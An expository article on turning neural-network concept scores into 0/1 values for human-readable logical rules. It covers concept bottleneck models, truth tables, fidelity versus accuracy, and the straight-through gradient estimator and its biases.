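# Discretising concept representations for human-readable rules in neural networks

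## Concept vectors, truth tables and rules

Discretising concept representations is a machine learning technique for turning part of a neural network's behaviour into logical rules that people can read. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the outputs match known answers. Its internal calculations use continuous quantities that mean little to people. Some networks therefore describe each input by scores for concepts that people already have names for, such as "bone spur" in an x-ray or "red wing" in a photograph of a bird. Rounding each score to either present or absent makes it possible to list which combinations of concepts lead to which output, and to condense the list into a rule. But rounding also prevents the standard method of training neural networks from working, and much of the technical work on the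 subject is about ways around this problem.

### Concept vectors and concept bottleneck models

A concept vector is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of one concept in an input. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, uses a picture of a living room as an example. The network scores the picture 0.6 for brightness, 0.8 for being indoors and 0.8 for containing a bed, so the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0.8). The last score is wrong because the room has no bed. A user who notices the mistake can change that score to 0, which shifts the network's answer towards "living room".

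A concept score that may take any value between 0 and 1 is a soft concept. A hard concept is either 0 or 1, or one choice among several. Wing colour is a property with several options, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes the usual way of encoding it: "wing colour" becomes a group of separate concepts, "has red wings", "has brown wings" and so on, with a 1 for the colour that applies and a 0 for the rest. (A "concept activation vector", despite the name, is a different object: a direction in the internal space of an already trained network, which researchers use to test how sensitive the network's predictions are to a concept.)

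The best-known architecture built on concept vectors is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern deep networks. They write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps an input x to k concept scores and f maps those scores to a prediction. Their two test cases recur throughout the literature. In one, the network grades the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it sorts 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. If the training data has concept labels, an ordinary network can easily be converted by resizing a layer to k units and adding a training penalty whenever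 a unit disagrees with its concept label.

The concept values that g passes to f can be soft or hard, a distinction explained in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024). A soft concept bottleneck model passes the predicted probabilities to the label predictor unchanged, so a score of 0.63 for a bone spur stays 0.63. A hard model first converts the probabilities to 0s and 1s. For concepts that can occur independently, it applies a threshold, typically 0.5, so 0.63 becomes 1. For mutually exclusive concepts, it uses argmax to pick the largest score, then sets that score to 1 and the others to 0, so scores of 0.5 for red wings, 0.3 for brown and 0.2 for black become 1, 0 and 0.

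Knab and colleagues found that most published models are soft. One attraction is accuracy, because a probability carries more information than a yes or a no. Some of that extra information may be unrelated to the concept's meaning, a problem known as leakage.

### From a table to a rule

Suppose that a hard concept bottleneck model decides whether an x-ray shows severe arthritis, using only two concepts. Two concepts with two values each allow four combinations, and a truth table lists the output for every one:

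| Bone spur | Narrowed joint space | Network's output: severe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A literal is a concept or its negation, for example "spur" or "NOT spur". Joining literals with AND gives a clause. (Logicians more often use "clause" for literals joined with OR, but work on rule extraction commonly uses it for an AND.) A rule is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, when it is an OR of such clauses. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe the standard recipe for getting from table to rule. Take each row whose output is 1, write down the concepts that are true and the negations of those that are false, and connect them with AND. Then connect the resulting clauses with OR. The second and fourth rows of the table give:

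severe = (NOT spur AND narrowed) OR (spur AND narrowed)

Since the rule holds with or without a bone spur, it shortens to "severe = narrowed". A radiologist might want to know that the network's output doesn't depend on bone spurs.

The recipe works because every cell in the table is 0 or 1. A row can record that a narrowed joint space is present, but not a score such as 0.63. With soft scores, nearly every x-ray would need its own row, and the table would be about as long as the dataset. Thresholding shortens the table by merging inputs. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of two samples with scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), which both become (0, 1) and so share a row. Merging them discards whatever distinguished the two samples. If the network still uses the original scores, it may treat the samples differently, and then no rule written in these two concepts can reproduce its behaviour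 exactly.

Fuzzy logic works with degrees of truth instead of definite values, and *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) provides software for it. By default, AND multiplies the scores, NOT p is 1 − p, and OR follows from the other two. These operations are useful in training, but under them the familiar ways of shortening a rule can change what it computes. If narrowing scores 0.63 and a spur scores 0.5, each clause of the arthritis rule comes to 0.315, and their fuzzy OR is 1 − (1 − 0.315)², or about 0.53. The shortened rule, "narrowed", gives 0.63, even though the two rules are equivalent for hard concepts.

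Truth tables can also be too large to fill in. A table over k concepts has 2^k rows, or about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 bird attributes. No dataset comes close to covering them all, so in practice researchers tabulate only the combinations that occur in their data.

### Why thresholds stop training

Training a neural network requires a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again and repeats. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the output back towards the input, multiplying together the derivatives of the steps in between.

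Now put a threshold in the path. Let w be a parameter of the concept predictor, s the score it helps to produce, b the hard value (1 if s is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) and L the loss. The chain rule of calculus gives:

dL/dw = dL/db × db/ds × ds/dw

The problem is the middle factor, db/ds. If the score for "bone spur" is 0.63 and the x-ray shows no spur, training should lower the score. But b stays at 1 for any score above 0.5, so lowering the score to 0.62 doesn't change the loss. The derivative db/ds is therefore zero, which makes the whole product zero, however large the error. Gradient descent gets no signal to lower the score, even though a drop of just over 0.13 would change b to 0. As Paulus and colleagues note, a step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, here at 0.5, where the slope is undefined.

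Argmax fails in the same way. Given the scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, it picks the third, and it still does if the second rises to 0.5 or 0.7. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) describes this problem for the more general operation of marking the k largest scores in a list. A small change can abruptly swap which entries are marked, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere else. A common continuous substitute is softmax, which spreads a total weight of 1 over the options. For the original three scores, the soft argmax of Paulus and colleagues returns weights of about 0.004, 0.042 and 0.953. These weights change with every small change in the scores, so training has a gradient to follow, but they are soft concepts again and do not fit in a truth table.

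Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, recall that early artificial neurons had hard thresholds, and that researchers replaced them with smooth S-shaped functions so that backpropagation could work. They also point out that a network can be trained without smooth functions. Many successful networks use the rectifier, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. The rectifier has a sharp corner at zero, but its slope is 1 for positive inputs, which lets through enough gradient to train the network, whereas a threshold is flat on both sides and lets none through.

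The hard models that Ragkousis and Parbhoo describe avoid passing gradients through the threshold during training. The concept predictor learns from human concept labels, the label predictor learns separately from the true concept values, and the threshold is applied only at test time. This requires correct concept labels for every training example. If the network has to discover its own concepts, or if errors in the final label are meant to improve the concept predictor, training needs a substitute for the threshold's missing gradient. The most common is the straight-through estimator, which uses the discrete value to compute the output and the gradient of a continuous stand-in to compute the update.

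### Two aims and two measures

Some people extract rules to understand a network that is already trained. In *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) start with a trained graph neural network, whose inputs are graphs such as molecules, and train a second network to imitate it and yield formulas. Others extract rules because they want to build a new system that reaches its decisions by readable steps. Barbiero and colleagues describe their method as explainable by design, because the constraints that lead to short rules are part of the architecture and the training.

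The two aims call for different yardsticks. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an explanation gives the same output as the network it explains. Formula accuracy is the share of inputs on which the extracted rule gives the correct label. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes them as follows, with f_R for the rule, f_N for the network and h for the correct answer:

fidelity = 1 − P(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x))

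accuracy = 1 − P(f_R(x) ≠ h(x))

The arthritis network shows how far apart they can lie. Imagine 100 x-rays, and suppose that in truth a case is severe only when both signs are present:

| Bone spur | Narrowed joint space | X-rays | Network's output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | not severe | not severe |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | severe | not severe |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | not severe | not severe |
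| 1 | 1 | 20 | severe | severe |

The rule "severe = narrowed" matches the network on all 100 x-rays and the correct label on 55, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy 55%. The rule "severe = spur AND narrowed" has 55% fidelity and 100% accuracy. A hospital should use the second rule for diagnosis, but an engineer trying to find out what is wrong with the network should use the first, because the second reveals nothing about the fault.

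Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network is wrong, a rule that copies the error loses accuracy, and one that corrects it loses fidelity. Zhou concludes that researchers should drop accuracy as a criterion when they want to understand a network, and drop fidelity when they want a good readable classifier. Bewley (2020) agrees in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* and sees no coherent halfway point between the two goals. In practice, the dilemma matters less for more accurate networks, because the two measures can disagree only on inputs that the network gets wrong. For a network that errs on 2% of inputs, they differ by at most two percentage points.

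Fidelity can still matter when a network is built to be readable. The networks of Barbiero and colleagues compute with continuous numbers, and the formula summarises that computation. On unfamiliar data, the formulas agreed with the network 99.9% of the time for bird species, but only 79% of the time for whether intensive-care patients would survive. Anyone who read the second formula as the network's actual reasoning would be misled in about one case in five.

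Published figures also need some care because papers define fidelity and accuracy differently. Barbiero and colleagues measure fidelity by comparing the written formula with the network, and they score the formula's accuracy as an average of F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. Azzolin and colleagues measure fidelity between the imitating network and the original, so high fidelity does not guarantee that the written formula matches either network. Their accuracy measure does test the formulas strictly, counting an input as an error if no clause fits it or if clauses for different classes both fit.

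In one experiment, the graph neural network had to recognise graphs containing exactly two of three shapes. It misclassified every training graph that contained all three, and the extracted formula included a clause that reproduced this mistake. The clause lowers the formula's accuracy on the training data, but it also shows an engineer where the network fails.

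## Choosing what to make discrete, and when

To extract rules from a network, a designer must choose how to turn scores into discrete values, where in the network to do it, and whether to do it during or after training. These choices determine which differences between inputs a rule can still express.

### Thresholds, argmax and cut-points

Suppose a network scores the wing colour of a bird at 0.40 for red, 0.35 for brown and 0.25 for black. Argmax turns these scores into (1, 0, 0), so the rule treats the bird as red-winged even though red scored only 0.05 higher than brown. A threshold of 0.5 turns them into (0, 0, 0), so the rule treats the bird's wings as having no colour.

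Softmax scores add up to 1, so at most one can exceed 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 either selects the same concept as argmax or selects nothing. If an x-ray instead has independent scores of 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.8 for a narrowed joint space, the threshold keeps both, but argmax drops the narrowing, even though a knee can have both. Argmax is safe only for mutually exclusive concepts. Even those may need an extra option, such as "not visible" for photographs that hide a bird's wings, because argmax always picks something.

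A threshold also depends on calibration, meaning how well a score matches the concept's actual frequency. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate concept scores before using them in decision rules, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. For mutually exclusive concepts they use temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same number and so never changes which concept scores highest. For independent concepts they use Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset, and the offset can move a score across 0.5.

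Argmax also works for concepts that nobody has labelled. Each concept can be represented by a prototype, a learned point in the network's internal space, and an input belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. Azzolin and colleagues score small pieces of a graph by their closeness to each prototype, then use argmax to pick one prototype for each piece.

Features such as age or a bank balance need cut-points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, draw lower and upper bounds for each feature at random and keep them fixed, so training only selects which bounds each rule uses. One of their rules for predicting whether a bank customer will open a term deposit contains the condition "36 < age < 60". They argue that sorting values into bins before training can bias the data. On a letter-recognition dataset, their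 method reached an F1 score of 96%, against 85% and 64% for two rule learners that need binning first, though those learners also search for rules differently.

Other methods learn the cut-point itself during training. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025), each cut-point b is a parameter of a smooth S-shaped function that becomes a hard step after training. Classification networks of this type use four or six cut-points per feature, but regression worked better with six or ten. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (2022) learns cut-points on weighted sums of several features. The resulting conditions are more flexible, but one like "0.3 × age + 0.002 × balance > 14" is hard to read.

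Even a simple cut-point can look strange in a rule. *BoolXLLM* (2026) gives "age > 36.33" as a typical product of standard binning. It instead shows a language model the features' names, descriptions and units and asks for sensible thresholds, such as "age > 35". The rule learner can then compare several candidates, which offers some protection if a round number is a poor place to cut.

### Before or after pooling

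Many inputs have several parts, and a network has to pool the concept vectors of the parts into one vector for the whole. Azzolin and colleagues do this with an elementwise maximum, which keeps the largest value in each position. Take a graph with two parts and three prototypes, for shapes called house, grid and wheel. The first part scores (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the second (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). The order of operations changes the result:

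| Order | Steps | Row in the truth table |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax, then maximum | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Maximum, then argmax | (0.40, 0.80, 0.25) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Threshold, then maximum | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Maximum, then threshold | (0.40, 0.80, 0.25) | (0, 1, 0) |

Azzolin and colleagues discretise before pooling. Each part is a one-hot vector, with a single 1, but the pooled row has two true concepts, so a rule can contain "house AND grid". Applying argmax after pooling would make such a rule impossible, because each graph would be assigned only one shape.

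With thresholds, the order of rounding and taking the maximum makes no difference, since the maximum exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one part's score does. The order would matter if the network averaged the scores instead. Scores of 0.90 and 0.05 average 0.475, which rounds to 0 even though one part almost certainly contains the concept. However, taking the maximum discards counts. A graph with two houses gets the same row as a graph with one, so no rule built on these rows can test for "at least two houses".

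Pooling also enlarges the truth table. With k thresholded concepts, the table can have 2^k rows, but if each input has a single part, assigned to one of m prototypes, it can have only m. After pooling, any non-empty set of prototypes can occur, so there can be 2^m − 1 rows if an input can have m or more parts. For the six prototypes in one of Azzolin and colleagues' experiments, that means 63 rows instead of 6. If every graph had at most two parts, there would be 21 (6 with one prototype and 15 with two).

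### During training or afterwards

The simplest procedure is to train with soft concepts and round them at the end. Training proceeds as usual, but the later layers may learn to rely on values that rounding removes. For example, suppose a label predictor outputs "severe" whenever the scores for bone spur and narrowing add up to more than 1.2. An x-ray with scores of 0.45 and 0.95 counts as severe, because they sum to 1.40. Rounding changes the scores to 0 and 1, which sum to only 1, so the x-ray no longer counts as severe. The loss in performance can be large. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026), a rule learner that mixed candidate conditions during training and picked definite ones only at the end scored about 8 points lower than one that used definite conditions throughout.

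Hard concept bottleneck models avoid this problem if their label predictor is trained on the true concept values, but the label predictor then encounters the concept predictor's mistakes only when the model is in use. Barbiero and colleagues round only when writing the truth table, so the network's accuracy doesn't change, but the rule may not match the network's behaviour.

Rounding at every training step, as Azzolin and colleagues do, means the later layers receive only 0s and 1s, so what they learn still holds when training ends. However, the gradient has to come from a continuous stand-in, which may not behave like the discrete network. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that paired discrete and continuous models are hard to keep alike, particularly when they are large. Training can also be unstable, because a score that drifts from 0.51 to 0.49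 switches the later layers' input from 1 to 0.

A compromise is to start soft and push the scores gradually towards 0 and 1. One way is to pass each score s through the S-shaped function

σ((s − 0.5)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and to lower the temperature τ as training proceeds. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which learns rules for predicting the next event in a sequence, proves that functions of this kind converge to hard steps as τ approaches 0. (A score of exactly 0.5 is an exception, since it stays at 0.5 at every temperature.) For a score of 0.63, the function gives:

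| Temperature τ | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.999998 | 0.0002 |

At the lowest temperature, the output is almost a hard concept, but the slope is nearly zero, so little training signal remains. If the temperature falls too fast, scores get stuck on whichever side of 0.5 they happen to be, and if it stays too high, the final rounding still changes the values. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* reports that lowering the temperature during training markedly improved convergence.

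The other gradual method adds an entropy penalty to the loss. For a concept vector p whose scores add up to 1, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ measures how evenly the scores in p are spread across the options. It is 1.08 for (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, but only 0.11 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and 0 for a one-hot vector. Minimising the ordinary loss plus λH(p), where λ sets the strength of the penalty, therefore favours nearly discrete scores. For independent concepts, the penalty for each score s is −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

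The penalty is equally low for confident right answers and confident wrong ones. If an x-ray without a bone spur scores 0.63 for "bone spur", the penalty pushes the score towards 1, although it should be near 0. A large λ can lock in such mistakes, and a small one may leave many intermediate scores. Even when scores are close to 0 or 1, later layers can use small differences between them, such as that between 0.98 and 0.99. Azzolin and colleagues tried an entropy penalty on the concept vector and found that it did not match rounding at every step. Barbiero and colleagues instead apply an entropy penalty to the weights that represent how relevant each concept is to a class, which encourages rules with few concepts rather than concept scores near 0 or 1.

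### Collisions and finer concepts

Whatever the method, rounding gives some different inputs the same values, as when (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both became (0, 1). Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same, while 0.49 and 0.51 become different values. This does no harm if the inputs that become identical have the same correct label. But if 100 x-rays round to the same values and 70 of them are severe, no rule over those values can classify more than 70 of the 100 correctly.

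Some of the information lost by discretising concepts may be better lost. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as the information about the label that soft concepts add to hard ones. They measure it by taking inputs with the same hard values and checking how far the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the label. This definition is broad enough to include real medical information. If badly narrowed joints tend to score 0.99 and slightly narrowed ones 0.60, the scores carry information about the degree of narrowing, which would still count as leakage.

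Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones to avoid collisions. "Narrowed joint space" could become "mildly narrowed" and "severely narrowed", each with its own labels. Cutting the existing score into bands, say 0.5 to 0.8 and above 0.8, would need no new labels, but a rule would then refer to the network's confidence, which may not reflect the state of the knee.

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a way to look for finer concepts automatically. The method starts from a network that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. For each concept, it splits the examples by whether the network finds the concept in them, and trains a sparse autoencoder on each group. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features. Each feature becomes a candidate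 sub-concept, and thresholding its activity gives 0/1 labels for training a new model. "Contains vegetables" might split into "contains onions" and "contains carrots". *Digging Deeper* (2026) adds another level, for example from "apple" to "red apple".

The new model's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original's. In a study, 20 participants accepted the name of a sub-concept as an example of its parent, or as the same thing, 68% of the time, against 4% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept only 55% of the time, so many of the automatic labels or names were poor. The new model also passes vectors to its label predictor, so these results do not show how much splitting would help a rule built on 0s and 1s.

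Splitting also lengthens the truth table, by an amount that depends on the coding. With narrowing now coded as absent, mild or severe, the arthritis table has 2 × 3 = 6 possible rows. Coding "mild" and "severe" as separate binary concepts gives 2³ = 8 rows, including two in which the joint is both mildly and severely narrowed.

*Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2024) avoids impossible combinations of concepts by letting a concept take several values and writing literals such as "bill = dagger". The number of combinations is then the product of the number of values each concept can take. In the paper's woodpecker example, the head is red or green and the bill is chisel-shaped, dagger-shaped or all-purpose, which makes 6 combinations, while five binary concepts would make 32. Rules also get shorter, because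 "head = red AND bill = dagger" describes a combination that would otherwise take five literals. Negation needs more care, because "NOT dagger" now means "chisel OR all-purpose".

Binary coding can also distort the scores. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a concept bottleneck model on a toy dataset with four classes of unequal size, using a separate yes-or-no score for each class. The model predicted the most common class too often and frequently scored several classes near 1 at once. Applying a threshold to such scores would put one example in several classes, like describing a bird's wings as both red and brown. A model that treated the four classes as one concept did much better, although it also had a penalty against irrelevant information. Taking the argmax of the separate scores would leave one class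 per example, but it would not correct the bias towards the most common class.

Even with a multi-valued concept, rules can be clumsy when the values have an order, because "at least mild" has to be written as "mild OR severe". Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez therefore give their rule learner ready-made "at least" and "at most" conditions, so a range of neighbouring values needs only one literal.

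## Training with argmax forward and a continuous gradient backward

The straight-through estimator backpropagates through hard concepts as if they were the soft scores they came from. It takes one line of code and often works well, but its gradient is usually wrong to some degree, and on one very simple problem it leads training to the wrong answer.

### How the method works

Suppose a network has to choose between red, brown and black wings for a photograph of a bird. The concept predictor produces a raw score for each colour, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into soft scores v. A training step then goes as follows:

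1. Find the largest entry of v and build the one-hot vector that marks it.
2. Pass the one-hot vector to the label predictor and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the one-hot vector. This gives the rate at which the loss would change if each entry could vary a little.
4. Copy that gradient to v, as if v had been the label predictor's input, and carry on backwards through softmax into the concept predictor.

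Only step 4 involves an approximation. The label predictor's own parameters get the exact gradient for the hard concepts they received, while the concept predictor's parameters get an estimate. In pseudocode:

```
logits = concept_predictor(x)
v      = softmax(logits)
hard   = one_hot(argmax(v))
c      = hard + v - stopgrad(v)
loss   = label_loss(label_predictor(c), y)
backpropagate(loss)
```

The fourth line relies on stopgrad, a function that returns its input unchanged but whose result backpropagation treats as a constant. In the forward pass, v and stopgrad(v) cancel, so c equals the one-hot vector. In the backward pass, hard and stopgrad(v) both count as constants, which leaves only the derivative of v. *Are Neural Nets Modular* (2020) gives the same formula with the terms reordered. For yes-or-no choices, the paper replaces the argmax with a test of whether the score exceeds 0.5.

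Now take v = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so that the one-hot vector is (1, 0, 0), and suppose step 3 gives the gradient (−1, 2, 0). More red would lower the loss, and more brown would raise it. Because softmax scores add up to 1, one score can rise only if others fall, so each entry of the gradient counts only relative to the average. Weighted by v, the average is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.1. Subtracting it from each entry and multiplying by the score gives the gradient on the logits:

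| Wing colour | Score | Incoming gradient | Minus the average | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | −1 | −1.1 | −0.55 |
| Brown | 0.3 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| Black | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.02 |

In matrix form, this multiplies the incoming gradient by diag(v) − vvᵀ, the derivative of softmax. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) includes this matrix in its definition of the estimator.

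Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so red goes up and brown goes down. With a step size of 0.1, the new scores are about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The argmax is still red, so the label predictor receives the same concept vector as before. Steps like this change the concept vector only once another score exceeds red's.

### From the perceptron to argmax

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron, an early neural network with a hard threshold. Its training rule ignored the threshold and used the derivative of the identity function, which is 1. Geoffrey Hinton proposed the modern version in a 2012 lecture, and Bengio and colleagues named it the straight-through estimator the following year. They tested it on a network for recognising handwritten digits, in which 2,000 on-off switches controlled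 which parts were active. The straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven designs they compared.

Those switches were random, and each came on with a probability given by an S-shaped function of its logit. Bengio and colleagues got better results when the gradient skipped the S-shaped function as well as the threshold. In the wing example, this would mean applying (−1, 2, 0) directly to the logits. The pseudocode above keeps the derivative of softmax, so very confident scores hardly move, even when they are wrong. For a yes-or-no concept with score p, the derivative is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

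In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) extended the method to choices among several categories. They add random noise to the logits, take the argmax in the forward pass and use the gradient of softmax in the backward pass. Azzolin and colleagues adopted this approach for their graph concepts, but take the argmax of the scores without adding noise.

### What the gradient approximates

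Without noise, the choice is deterministic, so scores of 0.5 for red, 0.3 for brown and 0.2 for black always give red. With the noise that Jang and colleagues add, the choice is sampled, and red comes up 50% of the time, brown 30% and black 20%. The main theoretical result about the straight-through estimator applies only to sampled choices.

Each draw is as hard as an argmax, and Sornwanee (2026), in *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective*, points out that differentiating through a draw still gives zero. But the average loss over many draws changes smoothly with the scores. Let eᵢ be the one-hot vector for category i, L(eᵢ) the loss when the network picks that category, and a the logits. The expected loss is

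J = Σᵢ vᵢ L(eᵢ)

and its exact gradient is

dJ/da = Σᵢ L(eᵢ) dvᵢ/da

Computing this requires running the later layers once for every category, or once for every combination of categories if there are several concepts, so training needs a method that takes less compute.

Liu and colleagues show how the straight-through estimator provides it. The scores always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and subtracting the same constant from every L(eᵢ) leaves the gradient unchanged. Subtracting the expected loss gives

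dJ/da = Σᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ [L(eᵢ) − L(eⱼ)] dvᵢ/da

The gradient now depends only on how much the loss would change if the network picked category i instead of j. Finding the exact change would require running the later layers on both. A cheaper way is to take the slope of the loss at eⱼ and extend it in a straight line to eᵢ:

L(eᵢ) − L(eⱼ) ≈ ∇L(eⱼ) · (eᵢ − eⱼ)

After this substitution, the part that contains only eⱼ drops out, again because the derivatives of the scores add up to 0. What remains is

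Σⱼ vⱼ [∇L(eⱼ) · dv/da]

The expression in brackets is the straight-through gradient when the network has picked category j, which is the gradient at that category's one-hot vector, passed back through softmax. The sum averages this over the network's random choices, so the average straight-through gradient is a first-order approximation of the exact gradient. It is first-order because it treats the loss as a straight line between eᵢ and eⱼ. The error is not necessarily small, since the two vectors are far apart and the loss may curve between them. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) notes that the approximation is exact on average if the loss is linear in the one-hot vector.

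As Wang and Bui state, the result also requires a temperature of 1, so the softmax in the backward pass uses the unscaled logits. Liu and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 worked better in their experiments. A higher temperature makes the gradient more stable but the approximation less accurate.

More importantly for concept models, the result does not cover a deterministic argmax. The exact gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the straight-through gradient has nothing useful to approximate. The deterministic version also uses only the slope at the top-scoring category, whereas the sampled version averages the slopes at all categories, weighted by their scores. This usually makes little difference when the top score is 0.98, but it can make a large difference when the top two scores are nearly tied and the choice of concept is still undecided.

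Wang and Bui replaced the sampled category with the argmax in part of the gradient calculation for ReinMax, a refinement of the straight-through estimator. The standard deviation of the gradient fell from 7.4 to 2.9, but the bias grew so much that the method no longer worked in practice.

With sampling, the same photograph can be assigned to different rows of the truth table on different passes, which is a drawback for rule extraction. A designer can sample during training and switch to argmax afterwards, but the network then runs differently from how it was trained.

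### A concept that learns the wrong value

*REBAR* (2017) uses a test problem small enough to work out by hand. A network has a single yes-or-no concept b, and the loss is (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for b = 0 and 0.3025 for b = 1, so the network should always choose 0.

Let p be the probability that the network picks b = 1. The expected loss is 0.2025 + 0.1p. Since the derivative of p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), the exact gradient on the logit is

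0.1 p(1 − p)

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so gradient descent keeps pushing p towards 0, as it should.

The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the loss, 2(b − 0.45), which is 1.1 at b = 1 and −0.9 at b = 0. The network picks 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average slope is 1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9. The expected straight-through gradient on the logit is therefore

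p(1 − p)(2p − 0.9)

| p | Exact gradient | Expected straight-through gradient | Effect of straight-through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.081 | p falls |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | p falls |
| 0.45 | 0.025 | 0 | p stays put |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | −0.080 | p rises |

Training stalls at p = 0.45, where the network picks the worse value 45% of the time. Below that point, the gradient has the wrong sign. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the straight-through gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, though not necessarily for more. But in this example, the sign can be wrong with only one neuron.

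With a deterministic argmax, p oscillates around 0.5 while b flips between 0 and 1. When p is just above 0.5, b is 1 and a gradient of about 0.275 pushes p down. When p is just below 0.5, b is 0 and a gradient of about −0.225 pushes it back up. Because the downward steps are larger, p takes more steps to rise than to fall, so b is 1 on about 45% of steps. Whether training ends on the right value depends largely on chance.

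Liu and colleagues tried a version of the problem with 128 sampled variables. The straight-through estimator did poorly with the original exponent of 2 and with exponents of 1.5 and 3.

The shape of the loss between 0 and 1 causes the problem, even though b never takes those intermediate values in the forward pass. Since b² = b when b is 0 or 1, the loss (b − 0.45)² equals 0.1b + 0.2025 at both values. The second formula has a slope of 0.1 everywhere, so its straight-through gradient is 0.1 p(1 − p), and p falls towards 0. Gourevitch and colleagues point out that the exact gradient depends only on the loss at the discrete values, whereas estimators of this kind also depend on how the loss continues between them. In a concept model, the label predictor determines that continuation, which can rarely be rewritten as a straight line.

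### Why it often works all the same

In the example, the slopes at 0 and 1 have opposite signs because the loss is lowest in between, at a value that b can't take. If the loss rises steadily from b = 0 to b = 1, both slopes are positive, and the straight-through gradient pushes towards 0 whichever value b takes. In simple concept models, the loss for any one input often only rises or only falls as a concept goes from 0 to 1. This is true of the usual classification loss if the label has two classes and the label predictor only adds up weighted concepts before its final sigmoid. The size of the gradient may still be wrong, which can matter when training adds up gradients from many inputs. If the label predictor has several layers, even the direction may be wrong.

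The estimator also needs only one forward and one backward pass, and its gradients vary less from draw to draw than those of many unbiased methods, which are right on average but often noisy. *MuProp* (2015) attributes the estimator's practical success to its similarity to ordinary backpropagation, although the paper's own unbiased method clearly beat it on certain tasks. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, where networks had to work out the structure of nested list operations, the straight-through estimator reached 66.3% accuracy, while four more elaborate methods scored between 66.3% and 68.1%. A biased gradient can evidently work well enough on some problems and fail on others.

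The label predictor can also compensate for some of the concept predictor's errors, because it gets exact gradients for the hard concepts and can adapt to whatever the concept predictor currently produces. This may explain some good results, but it also means that high accuracy does not prove that the concept predictor has learned the concepts well.

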